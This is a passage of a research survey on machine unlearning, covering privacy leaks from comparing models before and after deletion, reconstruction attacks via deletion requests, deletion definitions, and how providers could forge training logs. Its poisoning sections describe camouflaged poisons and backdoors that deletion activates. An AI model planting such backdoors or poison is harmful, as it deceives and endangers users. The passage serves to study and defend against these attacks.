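| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 38.3 points | 0.548 | 0.719 |
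| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 46.5 points | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The decision tree trained on Adult and the logistic regression leaked no information until a record was deleted. Chen and colleagues think trees are especially vulnerable because removing one record can change their structure. The attack failed almost completely on the MNIST network and on the small network trained on Adult, so a retrained model doesn't always reveal the deletion.

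Deleting people in batches weakens the attack a little. When ten of the 5,000 records were deleted together, the AUC for logistic regression on Insta-NY fell from 0.972 to 0.842. The attack was also weaker against SISA with five shards, since each record influences only one of the five models that the provider averages. Publishing only the top class's confidence still left the AUC around 0.95. Publishing only the predicted label brought it close to 0.5, although other attacks can partly reconstruct confidence scores from labels. Differentially private training with ε = 4.64 also reduced it to about 0.51–0.52. That is much better protection than ε = 4.64 guarantees, and a stronger attack might learn more from the same models.

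### Exposing people who stay

Alice may accept the risk of exposing herself, but her deletion can also expose people who did not request one. Chen and colleagues found only a small effect. After a single deletion from Insta-NY, comparing the two models helped identify the remaining training records, but the AUC stayed below 0.6.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect. The attacker gets 5% of the training data deleted, and the provider retrains the network from scratch. For any other image, she compares the network's confidence in the correct label before and after retraining. Both networks have memorised the images that remain in the training data and are confident about them, while their confidence varies more on images that were never in it. The test used 500 retained images and 500 unused ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

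| Data | Network | Accuracy from the original model | Accuracy from the retrained model | Accuracy from the change between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All-CNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN | All-CNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

The networks classified every training image correctly, so they had memorised a lot, and a single model already leaked information about its training data. Some of the gain from comparing two models may come from seeing a second training run. Two networks trained on identical data from different random starts would also agree more on their training images than on new ones. Differential privacy reduced the attack to 51–53%, but it lowered accuracy on new images by 33 to 43 points, which would make most of these networks useless.

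Xue and colleagues also state a theorem that a second model helps exactly when unlearning changes predictions differently for members and non-members. The proof also requires that this difference isn't already visible in a single model's outputs.

Deleting one person's record can reveal someone else's. Suppose five people report the values 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the provider publishes the median, 40. Alice, whose value is 60, then has her record deleted. With an even number of records, the provider publishes the lower of the two middle values, which is now 30. Alice learns that someone else's value is 30, which she could not have learned by staying. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (February 2026) gives this example.

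The paper demonstrates a similar attack on k-means clustering. When an attacker deletes one of her own points from the right-hand cluster, the cluster's centre moves, and a point from the left-hand cluster may switch sides. If the left-hand cluster had five points with mean 10 and now has four with mean 9, the point that switched was 50 − 36 = 14. The attacker doesn't know the cluster sizes, but she can try different sizes until the implied number of moved points is a whole number. In simulations on data along a line, the attacker identified several other people's points this way.

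### Reconstructing almost everyone

An exact median reveals someone's value even if nobody deletes their data, so a leak after deletion could be attributed to the median itself. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* therefore adapts a counting task that a provider can answer privately as long as it answers only once.

Each record is a whole number from 1 to n. The private dataset D contains half of these numbers, once each. The attacker has added 3n copies of every number. The provider counts the copies of each number and publishes how many of these counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes this answer by at most 1, so noise of about 1/ε is enough for differential privacy, regardless of the number of records.

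Suppose n = 4 and D contains 1 and 3. The attacker wants to know how many of the numbers 1 and 2 are in D.

| Number | Copies at the start (remainder) | After she deletes two copies each of 1 and 2 | After she deletes one more copy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 (1) | 11 (2) | 10 (1) |
| 2 | 12 (0) | 10 (1) | 9 (0) |
| 3 | 13 (1) | 13 (1) | 13 (1) |
| 4 | 12 (0) | 12 (0) | 12 (0) |
| Published answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

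After the first deletions, a number she asked about leaves a remainder of 2 only if D contains it. The answer of 1 means that exactly one of the two numbers is in D. The last deletion restores the original remainders, so she can ask about a different set of numbers.

She can ask n such questions. Dwork and Yekhanin had already shown that n well-chosen ones are enough to reconstruct almost all of D, unless the typical error in the answers is at least on the order of √n. For n = 1,000,000 that is about 1,000, so noise of 10 or 20 per answer doesn't stop her.

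This version of the attack needs 3n² of the attacker's own records. To reduce this number, the paper builds the questions into the task. The attacker contributes only blank records, and the number of blanks determines which batch of fixed questions about D the provider answers. Each time she deletes 3k blanks, the provider moves on to the next batch. Here k is large enough for the provider to count the blanks privately. If each batch has t questions, she needs 3kn/t blanks. With n = 1,000,000, 10,000 questions per batch and k = 10, that is 3,000 blanks. D holds 500,000 records, so the blanks make up about 0.6% of the dataset.

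The theorem shows that, as n grows, a provider can answer the task once with differential privacy whose ε and δ both shrink towards zero. But if it keeps answering accurately after each deletion, an attacker can reconstruct all but a vanishing share of the dataset. The number of records she must control has to grow with n, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The theorem's δ shrinks much more slowly than people usually require. For fixed ε and δ, she must control more than the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² records, an expression that equals about 1,150 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001.

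Retraining produces an accurate answer to the task every time, so it leaks the dataset. Any definition under which retraining counts as valid deletion therefore allows this leak. That includes the definitions of Ginart, Guo, Sekhari, Gupta and their colleagues.

### When the later models are enough

An observer who never saw the original model can sometimes still identify a deleted record. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, consider someone who sees only what the provider publishes after the deletion. They leave out before-and-after comparisons because, in their view, the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request.

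In their first example, records can be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the provider publishes the exact sum. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, so the first sum is −1 or 1. Suppose everyone with a negative record leaves if the sum is negative, and everyone with a positive record leaves otherwise. The new sum is then 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Although the deletion is exact, an observer who knows how people react can tell from the new sum whether the deleted records included −1 or 1, without seeing the first sum or the deletion requests.

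Even Gupta and colleagues' adaptive certificate allows this kind of leak. Suppose a provider recomputes an exact median after every change, which satisfies the certificate with ε = δ = 0. The first median is Carol's value. A requester who sees it replaces other people's records, one by one, with copies of that value. When Carol later replaces her own record, the median is still her old value, as long as the requester has overwritten at least one lower and one higher record. Chourasia and Shah show that if Carol's change is the tenth, the median reveals her old value with probability at least 99.2%. Retraining leaks the same value, because the remaining data contain copies of it. In the attack on SISA, by contrast, adaptive requests made the result of unlearning differ from that of retraining.

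Information about deleted records can also survive in what the provider stores privately between deletions. Chourasia and Shah describe a provider that publishes a noisy count after every change and secretly tallies how many deleted records had the property it counts. At step j, it adds the tally divided by j to the published count. This shifts the count by at most 1, which the noise is enough to hide, so each release meets its certificate. They conclude that an observer who watches long enough will identify any deleted record.

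Their proof doesn't establish this because it adds up the largest possible evidence from each release, ε/j. That sum grows without limit, but the average evidence per release shrinks in proportion to 1/j², so its sum is finite. At ε = 1, someone trying to identify a record deleted at step 100 would be right at most 52.5% of the time, however long she watched.

A small change to the example makes the conclusion true. Suppose the provider remembers whether one deleted patient had a disease and, if so, adds 1 to every later count. With Laplace noise of scale 1, each release still has a certificate with ε = 1. An observer who knows the true count can average 100 releases and guess the patient's disease status correctly more than 99.9% of the time. A provider with many deleted patients could leak all their records by cycling through them. A certificate for each published model is therefore not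 enough to protect deleted data if the provider keeps a state that depends on it.

Chourasia and Shah rule out such secret states. They also require each model published after a deletion to be close to the output of some procedure that never receives the deleted record. They prove that a method meets this requirement under adaptive requests if it meets it for fixed requests and is differentially private for the records that stay. If the limit for fixed requests is 0.1 and the privacy limit is 0.05, both measured in Rényi divergence, and the requester has seen 20 earlier models, the limit for adaptive requests is 0.1 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.1.

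Protecting a deleted record also requires some privacy for the records that remain. If a requester can test the first model for Alice's record, the requester can edit the other records so that Bob's is present or absent depending on the result. After Alice's record is deleted, anyone who can test the new model for Bob's record learns something about whether Alice's was in the original data. If each test's hit rate is 0.8 higher than its false-alarm rate, the difference for the combined test is 0.64.

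### Definitions that go beyond retraining

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion-compliance by comparing the real world with one where the user who requested deletion never contacted the provider. The provider's memory and everything other people have seen must have nearly the same joint distribution in both worlds. Erasing a file isn't enough if the gap it leaves in storage reveals its size. Later papers also call this definition "deletion-as-compliance" or "deletion-as-confidentiality".

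This definition protects Alice from comparisons, but it forbids anyone from ever seeing anything that depends on her data, even before she asks for deletion. A public bulletin board can't meet it, because other people read her post while it was up. An exact sum can't either, because her value changed the total. Garg and colleagues accept that a provider under their basic definition can't share data with others, and they describe a variant for providers that pass deletion requests on to the recipients.

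Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that deletion and privacy are separate goals. They require only that someone could reproduce the provider's state after a deletion from what everyone else has seen. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, propose a similar definition called deletion-as-control. They replay other people's messages to the provider unchanged, leave Alice out, and require that some plausible random draws would lead the provider to the same state. If Bob copied Alice's post before she deleted it, his copy can stay because it is part of his own messages. Both definitions accept retraining, so neither prevents the counting attack.

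Gao and colleagues proposed a weaker form of deletion-compliance in 2022. If Alice contributes two records and deletes one, others may know that a deletion took place, but they must not be able to tell which record she deleted. Bulletin boards still fail this requirement because readers can see which post is gone, and sums fail because the size of the drop reveals which record was removed.

Message boards fail Chourasia and Shah's definition because later deletion requests can depend on the contents of a deleted post. Suppose a requester deletes Alice's post, then deletes Bob's if Alice had mentioned him or Charlie's if she hadn't. An observer could tell from the remaining posts whether Alice mentioned Bob, and no procedure without access to her post can reproduce that information.

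*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* proposes a definition that protects the people who stay. For deletions y₁ to y_k fixed in advance, there must be a simulator Sim such that

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k))

The simulator receives only the first published output and the deleted values, and has to produce the whole sequence of outputs. If it can, the later outputs reveal nothing more about the remaining records. An exact sum passes this test, because anyone who knows that the sum was 500 and the deleted value was 70 can work out that the new sum is 430. A bulletin board that displays every record also passes. The median fails, because knowing that the median was 40 and the deleted value was 60 isn't enough to work out that the new median is 30. Stronger versions of the definition let the attacker choose each deletion after seeing the earlier outputs.

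| Definition | What it protects | What it rules out | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion-compliance (Garg and colleagues) | Deleted data, including before the request | Exact sums, bulletin boards, sharing with third parties | Anything Alice told other people herself |
| Deletion-as-control (Cohen and colleagues) | Deleted data, from the provider's later use | Any later state that other people's messages can't explain | Alice, if someone compares versions; people who stay |
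| Gao and colleagues | Which of a person's records left | Exact sums, bulletin boards | The fact that a deletion took place |
| Chourasia and Shah | Deleted data, in each later release | Exact sums, bulletin boards, secret states | Anything visible only by comparing releases |
| *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* | People who stay | Exact medians, accurate answers to the counting task | The deleted records |

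The last definition doesn't require any deletion. A provider that ignores every request satisfies it, because the simulator can repeat the first output. The definition therefore has to accompany an unlearning certificate and can't replace one.

### Is the deletion to blame, or the task?

Someone could reply that these leaks come from what the provider chose to compute. The 2026 paper gives an extreme case, a function that publishes nothing while there are at least n records and publishes all of them once there are fewer. If deleting Alice's record leaves fewer than n, it would be odd to blame the deletion for the leak. The counting theorem partly supports this reply, because its proof uses only the accuracy of the answers. Any method that stays accurate after every deletion leaks the dataset, whether or not it imitates retraining.

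But the reply doesn't make the retraining standard safe. If accurate answers after every deletion are dangerous, the provider shouldn't publish them, but a provider that follows the retraining standard will. Checking the first release wouldn't reveal the problem, because one answer can be differentially private, but an attacker who can delete records can obtain thousands of answers about other people's data. Providers therefore need to assess the whole sequence of releases, even if they think the task is at fault.

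It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary models. The counting task is artificial, and nobody has proved a comparable result for a typical classifier. In experiments on people whose data was not deleted, results range from an AUC below 0.6 to an accuracy of 94%, and the highest figures come from networks that had memorised their training data.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* gives a way to protect the people whose records remain, for models that can be computed from a small number of sums over the records. The provider adds noise to each sum once, at the start, and then subtracts the exact contribution of each deleted record. The error doesn't grow with the number of deletions, whereas protecting the deleted records as well requires an error that grows at least logarithmically with that number. The method works for least-squares regression but not for a neural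 network trained by gradient descent.

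## Can an attacker who supplies data or requests defeat deletion?

A certificate guarantees that the unlearned model is close to one retrained on the retain set R. It doesn't guarantee that the retrained model is accurate or that deletion is quick, and R may still contain harmful records that nobody has asked to remove. An attacker who contributes training records or deletion requests can therefore do damage while the guarantee still holds.

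### Making deletion slow

Guo and colleagues' method for linear models keeps a running total of its estimated residual gradients, and retrains from scratch when the total exceeds a budget. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, designed training records that use up this budget quickly. Each deletion adds an amount proportional to

‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖

where s is the Newton step and X is the table of retained inputs. The attacker takes ordinary images, keeps their correct labels and adjusts the pixels to make this product as large as possible. In principle she has to retrain the model after every adjustment, because the images affect the model and the model affects s. In practice, a few poisoned images hardly change the model, so she can ignore that effect. She can also maximise the length of s alone. These two shortcuts cut the time needed to craft the images from 39 seconds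 to 9 and barely weakened the attack.

Marchant and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The attacker could change each pixel by 5% of its range on average.

| Data | Poisoned records | Deletions before first retraining: ordinary records | Deletions before first retraining: poisoned records | Share of deletions that trigger retraining in the long run: ordinary → poisoned |
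|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | 40 | 71.6 | 18.5 | 1.3% → 4.4% |
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 20 | 132 | 8.2 | 0.7% → 7.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 119 | 38.9 | 0.8% → 2.2% |
| Human activity sensors | 20 | 42.2 | 9.0 | 2.4% → 9.4% |

The last column comes from longer runs with 500 poisoned records. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had no access to the training data and used similar images instead.

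The attack would raise the average time per deletion from about 0.14 to 1.24 seconds at the speeds Guo and colleagues measured for the 3s and 8s. That is nearly nine times as long, but still about 13 times faster than retraining for every request. With less noise and a weaker penalty, the provider had to retrain at the first poisoned deletion.

The certificate remains true because the provider retrains before the error exceeds the limit. It would fail only if the provider skipped the retraining to save time.

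The provider can defend itself with a stronger penalty. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 let the provider process 512 poisoned deletions, rather than 8, before retraining, but lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%. The provider could also reject records with unusually large influence, but some honest records have large influence too.

Crafted records can't slow down methods whose running time doesn't depend on the data, such as exact updates for least squares. The methods of Neel, Sekhari and their colleagues set the number of steps and the noise from worst-case bounds, so crafted records can't make their updates longer either, although Marchant and colleagues expect their attack to carry over to these methods. Worst-case bounds are looser, so they require extra noise.

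### Deletions that activate an attack

In ordinary data poisoning, an attacker adds training records that make the model misbehave as soon as the provider deploys it. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) showed how an attacker can delay the effect. She adds poison records together with camouflage records that cancel them, then asks the provider to delete the camouflage when she wants the model to misbehave.

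The cancellation is easiest to see when the label y is −1 or 1 and the loss is −y·f(x), where f(x) is the model's score for input x. A poison record (x, 1) adds −f(x) to the total loss, and a camouflage record (x, −1) adds +f(x). These cancel for every setting of the weights, so training proceeds as if neither record were there. Deleting the camouflage record leaves the poison's −f(x) in the loss.

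A provider could easily spot identical images with opposite labels, so Di and colleagues use a subtler method for neural networks. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label one photograph of a dog as a cat. She computes the gradient that would train the model to make this mistake, and alters cat photographs until their combined gradient points the same way. She then trains her own model on the poisoned data and alters dog photographs so that their gradient points towards the correct label. Every image keeps its correct label, and no pixel value changes by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong.

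On CIFAR-10, with poison and camouflage each equal to 0.6% of the training data, the camouflage hid a working poison at least 70% of the time for four network designs and about 30% of the time for two others. Accuracy on other photographs barely changed. An attacker can test sets of poison and camouflage on her own computer and submit only one that works. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, ten attempts give her an 89% chance of at least one success. The attack was harder on Imagenette and Imagewoof, two sets of larger photographs. The attacker had to alter about 13% of the training images, the poison worked in only 25–50% of trials, and accuracy sometimes shifted by up to 7 points.

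In these experiments the provider deletes the camouflage by retraining from scratch, so the certificate holds with ε = δ = 0. An approximate certificate doesn't prevent the attack either, because it requires the unlearned model to behave like the retrained one, including its mistakes. If retraining activates the attack 80% of the time, a certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 allows the attack to fail at most 0.2 · e^0.1 = 22.1% of the time, so the attack must succeed at least 77.9% of the time.

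Di and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's design and can compute gradients on a similar trained model, although the attack also transferred to other designs. Later attacks plant a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify any input that contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. *ReVeil* (2025) conceals a backdoor with camouflage records that the attacker can prepare without access to the provider's model. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) keeps all labels correct and uses substitute models to imitate the provider's training and unlearning. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the attacker puts the trigger both in images of the target class and in images that the provider will later delete. The two groups teach the model conflicting responses to the trigger, and unlearning the second group removes the conflict.

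Filters give limited protection. Di and colleagues found that their poison and camouflage images have similar internal features, so defences that look for unusual features would miss them. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) attacks unlearning with ordinary-looking images, and none of the passive detectors it tested on CIFAR-10 flagged them. A provider that checks for backdoors only after the original training will miss a camouflaged one. It could repeat the checks after every deletion, which takes more computing time, but a check for triggers won't find an attack that targets a single photograph the provider has never seen.

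### Deleting poison that the provider has found

A provider that has identified the poisoned records can put them in the forget set. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practical unlearning methods then remove the damage. The researchers gave eight methods the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used for training. The models were a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on film reviews.

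Some of the poisons were designed to cause a particular mistake or to lower accuracy in general. Another, harmless kind served only as a test. Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise to 750 training images and kept a copy of the noise. After training, they measured how closely the gradient of the loss with respect to each original image's pixels aligned with that image's noise. For a model never trained on the noise, this score would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training shifted the mean by 0.346, and unlearning with noisy gradient descent reduced the shift only to 0.234.

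A shift of 0.234 reveals little about a single image, but the average over 750 images has a standard error of 0.037, so an average shift of 0.234 is more than six standard errors. Retraining would produce an average shift that large less than once in ten billion runs. If at least half of all unlearning runs produced one, no certificate with δ = 0 and ε below 22 could hold.

The table shows results for ResNet-18. The attacker designed the harmful images in the last column to lower accuracy and could alter them without limit.

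| Method | Noisy images caught at 1% false alarms | Accuracy in the noise test | Accuracy after deleting 750 harmful images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 2.8% | – | 81.7% |
| Continued training on R | 2.8% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Continued training, last layers only | 2.7% | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Retraining the last layers | 2.6% | 88.8% | 49.9% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 1.5% | 87.3% | – |
| Gradient ascent on F | 1.8% | 62.1% | 10% |
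| SCRUB | – | – | 85.5% |
| Full retraining | 1% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

SCRUB trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on R and disagree with it on F. The paper describes SCRUB as completely failing against the harmful images, but by the paper's figures it recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and continued training on R recovered about 80%. The paper's title fits the other poisons better, since no method fully removed the noise or the poisons meant to cause particular mistakes. The image evidence for poisons of this last kind is weaker, because the attack worked on only about 30% of the target photographs before any unlearning.

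Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on linear models. One is that deleting poison requires a larger change to the model than deleting the same number of ordinary records, so the methods run out of computing time. The other is that the change lies in directions along which the clean data vary little. In their regression test, the clean inputs varied strongly along 50 directions, with only 1/10,000 as much variance along the other 950. If a gradient step halves the error along the strong directions, halving it along the weak ones takes about 14,000 steps. More training on R therefore takes many steps to undo a poison that moved the model along the weak directions. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the provider has to use the poisoned records themselves.

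These failures don't break any certificate, because the methods had none at the settings tested. A certificate with a small ε would help here, because a trigger that rarely works on retrained models would then rarely work on the unlearned one. For large networks, though, such a certificate requires either too much noise or about as much computation as retraining.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, removed simpler backdoors in earlier studies, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found no setting of SSD that removed their poisons. They attribute the difference to their stronger attacks. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success depends heavily on the attack. One method kept a CIFAR-10 network accurate after deleting 2,500 mislabelled images but not after deleting 5,000. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of the term "machine unlearning",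 describes poisoning tests as especially informative because they check the model's behaviour, not only whether it can still reproduce a deleted text.

### Poison that stays in the retain set

A provider rarely finds every poisoned record, so retraining on R trains the model on the remaining poison again. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) compared unlearning methods when only part of the poison had been identified. Full retraining removed 41% of the poison's effect, SSD removed 83%, and the paper's improved version of SSD removed 94%. The improved version lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 5.7 for SSD.

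*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) adds new parameters to the network during unlearning, steers the effect of the corrupted records into them, and then removes those parameters. It keeps training on the retained data R, even though R may contain undiscovered corrupted records, because leaving R out would make the model less useful.

A method that removes poison more effectively than retraining conflicts with certified unlearning. If we treat Schoepf and Foster's percentages as probabilities, the poison survives 59% of the time after retraining and 6% of the time after their method. The ratio is about 9.4, so with δ = 0 a certificate would need an ε of at least 2.2 to allow both rates. Providers therefore need separate goals for removing undiscovered poison and for proving that they have honoured a deletion request.

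### Choosing which records to delete

People can also damage a model with deletion requests alone. Cianfarani and Cohen study how much the result depends on what the requesters know. They call requests "individual" if each person decides from their own record and the published models, and "collective" if the requesters also know the rest of the training data. For example, a writers' guild acts collectively if its members vote to withdraw all their novels together.

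The proofs use a simple task in which the population consists of groups and everyone in a group has the same label. The model memorises the label of every group in its training data and guesses the rest. Deleting some of a group's records changes nothing, but deleting all of them makes the model wrong about half of that group.

Choosing the most damaging deletions is then a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing items with the greatest total value that fit in a bag of limited capacity. Each item is a group, its weight is the number of records in the group, its value is the group's share of the population, and the bag's capacity is the number of deletions allowed. Collective requesters know the weights, while individual requesters know only the weights' distribution and learn a group's size by deleting it.

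Suppose two equally common groups have about 500 records each, and the requesters may delete 500 records. Each group has roughly a 50% chance of being small enough to delete completely. Collective requesters, who know the data, pick the smaller group and succeed about 75% of the time, while individual requesters have to guess and succeed about 50% of the time. Deleting a whole group raises the error rate by 25 points, so the expected increases are 18.75 and 12.5 points. Knowing the data can therefore make requests at least 1.5 times as damaging.

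Seeing new models between deletions also helps individual requesters, because they learn from the size of a deleted group what they can still delete. In an example with three groups, this raised the expected damage by a factor of 1.064. The timing of retraining makes no difference for collective requesters with unlimited computing power, because the final model depends only on which records are gone, and they can work out the best set in advance. Upper limits on the other gaps are unknown.

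Cianfarani and Cohen also tried practical strategies on a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. One deletes the images with the highest Shapley values first. An image's Shapley value is the average gain in accuracy from adding it to subsets of the training data. They approximated these values with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The provider retrained after every 1,000 deletions. After 9,000 deletions, accuracy was 83.2% with random requests, 81.6% with Shapley values computed once, and 62.7% with Shapley values recomputed as deletions proceeded.

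The drop to 62.7% doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the best possible list. A ranking computed once is a poor list, perhaps because it ignores that similar images can replace one another. Recomputing the values requires only the remaining data, so a collective requester could do it before sending any request by training her own copies of the model. The 19-point difference therefore reflects better planning more than any information from the provider's models. A version for individual requesters, who don't know the other training images, did less damage than random deletion.

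All these results hold under retraining, so the certificate remains true. SCRUB appeared more resistant, as its accuracy did not fall after 9,000 deletions when Shapley values were computed once. But a method that stays accurate where retraining does not must produce different models from retraining, and SCRUB has no certificate. Requests can also do harm that doesn't show up in accuracy on ordinary inputs. Hsu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhao and colleagues in which a few malicious requests made a model easier to fool with slightly altered inputs.

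Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that the provider could collect new data similar to the deleted data and continue training on it, but they haven't tested this. The provider would have to pay for the new data, and choosing it this way could weaken the certificate. For example, if the provider replaces deleted photographs of cats with other photographs of cats, the new model may reveal what kind of record people deleted. Training on new records is safe if the provider chooses them without looking at the deleted data, F.

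## How can an outsider check that deletion took place?

A certificate guarantees nothing if the provider never runs the certified algorithm. A provider could leave its model unchanged and claim to have deleted Alice's record, to avoid retraining and keep whatever accuracy the record contributed. Alice can't confirm the deletion from the model's weights, so she needs other evidence.

### Different records, same weights

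*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on single training steps. Each step of stochastic gradient descent depends only on the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have the same average.

Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss (w − x)²/2, so that record x has the gradient w − x. At w = 1, the batch {3, 7} has an average gradient of −4, and a step of size 0.1 moves w to 1.4. The batch {4, 6} has the same average gradient and also moves w to 1.4. A provider that has to delete the record 3 can therefore claim that it used {4, 6} all along, since the final weight is consistent with either batch.

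A log of the training run doesn't prove that deletion took place either. In proof of learning, the provider saves the weights and the batch at every step. A verifier repeats each step and accepts the log if the results match within a small tolerance, which allows for rounding differences between computers. The scheme was a defence against thieves, who have only the final model and would have to invent a whole log. A provider already has the real log, so it only has to replace the batches that contained the deleted record. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that if two datasets come from the same population, the chance of finding a near match approaches 1 as the batches grow. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) extends the idea to providers that want to deny ever having used a record.

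Thudi and colleagues conclude that approximate unlearning is ill-defined if it only requires weights that training without F could have produced, because the original weights may already meet that requirement. The two inequalities of a certificate avoid this problem because they compare the probabilities of all possible outcomes. But an outsider cannot determine those probabilities from a single model, so they have to check which algorithm the provider ran.

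### How easy is forging?

Forging is harder with many weights, because the replacement batch has to match the gradient for every one of them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how close the known attacks come on four small networks. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, honest recomputation of a step came within about 0.000001 of the logged weights. When the attacker had to replace a whole batch, the forged step missed by at least 10,000 times the honest error, so a verifier who has measured that error would notice the forgery.

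Forging a step is easier when only one record in a large batch has to be replaced, because the others stay. The errors in those forged steps were about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. They were smallest for records that the model already fitted well, whose gradients are small and easy to imitate. But training uses each record many times, including early on when its gradient is large, and the forger has to replace it every time. The attacks worked best with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose coarse rounding also makes honest errors larger. With that format, some forged steps had errors no larger than those of honest steps.

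Choosing the tolerance is difficult. Baluta and colleagues argue for zero, because the same seeds, software and hardware should reproduce every number exactly, and the known attacks never achieve an exact match. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that the error is zero under those conditions, but found errors of about 0.000001 between two models of graphics processor. A verifier who insists on zero would therefore reject an honest provider that trained on different hardware, while a looser tolerance makes forgery easier.

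Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, study how rare suitable replacement records are. In least squares, a record's gradient is its input multiplied by the model's error. The input (1, 2) with error 3 has the gradient (3, 6), and so does the input (3, 6) with error 1, but an input that isn't on the line through these two can't produce this gradient. More generally, the paper proves that the volume of records matching a gradient within a tolerance τ shrinks like τ^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of input values and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d = 102, r = 2 and τ = 0.1, this expression equals 10⁻⁵⁰, leaving out constants.

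A randomly drawn record will therefore almost never work. Dixit and colleagues argue that forged batches would look unusual enough for a statistical test to catch, but the theorem doesn't quite show this. Near-copies of the deleted record fill only a tiny volume, but they have nearly the same gradient and look ordinary.

Besides altering logs after training, a provider can cheat during retraining, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. The provider uses only retained records but chooses the batches so that the new model keeps information about the deleted ones. Every step in the log is genuine, so recomputing it reveals no error. But the resulting model doesn't have the same distribution as an honestly retrained one, because honest retraining draws its batches at random.

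### What other evidence could an outsider ask for?

| Evidence | What the checker needs | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | All saved weights and batches | The listed records could have produced each step | Forged batches; how the provider selected records |
| Planted records | Records added before training, and the model's answers | The model no longer reacts to those records | Everyone else's records |
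| Cryptographic proof | Commitments to the data and the model | A stated computation ran on the committed data | Other copies; whether the computation removes influence |
| Statistical audit | Hundreds of training and deletion runs | The attack used found little or no leak | Better attacks; what the provider did with a real request |
| Executable certificate | The provider's own records | The computed model is close enough to the retrained one | Whether the provider told the truth about its data |

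### Planted records

Athena, a system by Sommer and colleagues (2022), lets users prepare a test before training starts. A user plants a backdoor by adding a trigger pattern to some of her records and giving them a wrong label. The pattern should stop working once the provider has deleted those records.

Suppose the pattern works 90% of the time on a model that kept the records and 10% of the time on one that never had them. The user tries it on ten inputs and accuses the provider if it works at least five times. If the ten results are independent, she accuses an honest provider about 0.16% of the time and misses a dishonest one about 0.015% of the time.

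If the pattern still works, that is strong evidence that the provider didn't delete the records. Its failure is much weaker evidence of deletion, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a dishonest provider can pass the test and still keep information about the deleted data. The test also works only for someone who planted a pattern before training, and mislabelled records are a mild form of poisoning. The noisy images that Pawelczyk and colleagues used are less harmful, but detecting their traces requires the model's gradients, which most services don't reveal.

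### Proving that a computation ran

Cryptography can let an outsider check what the provider computed without trusting the provider's account. The provider publishes commitments, which are short strings that fix the training data and the model without revealing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that the committed values satisfy a stated relation and reveals nothing else.

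*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the relation for retraining into two parts. The new dataset must be the old one without the records requested for deletion, and the new model must be the result of training on it. The system gives each record a hidden bit that switches the record on or off in every gradient calculation. Deleting a record means changing its bit, so outsiders don't learn which records were deleted or how many. Additional bits can switch off parts of a record, such as the pixels that show a face.

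Two earlier systems also aim to verify retraining. Weng and colleagues (2024) run the computation inside trusted hardware, a sealed area of a processor that can attest to what it executed. Eisenhofer and colleagues (2025) combine SNARKs, which are short proofs that a verifier can check quickly, with hash chains, which expose any later change to a recorded sequence. Wang and colleagues point out that neither system stops a provider from selecting convenient batches. The proof is still valid in that case because the provider did run gradient descent on the batches it picked.

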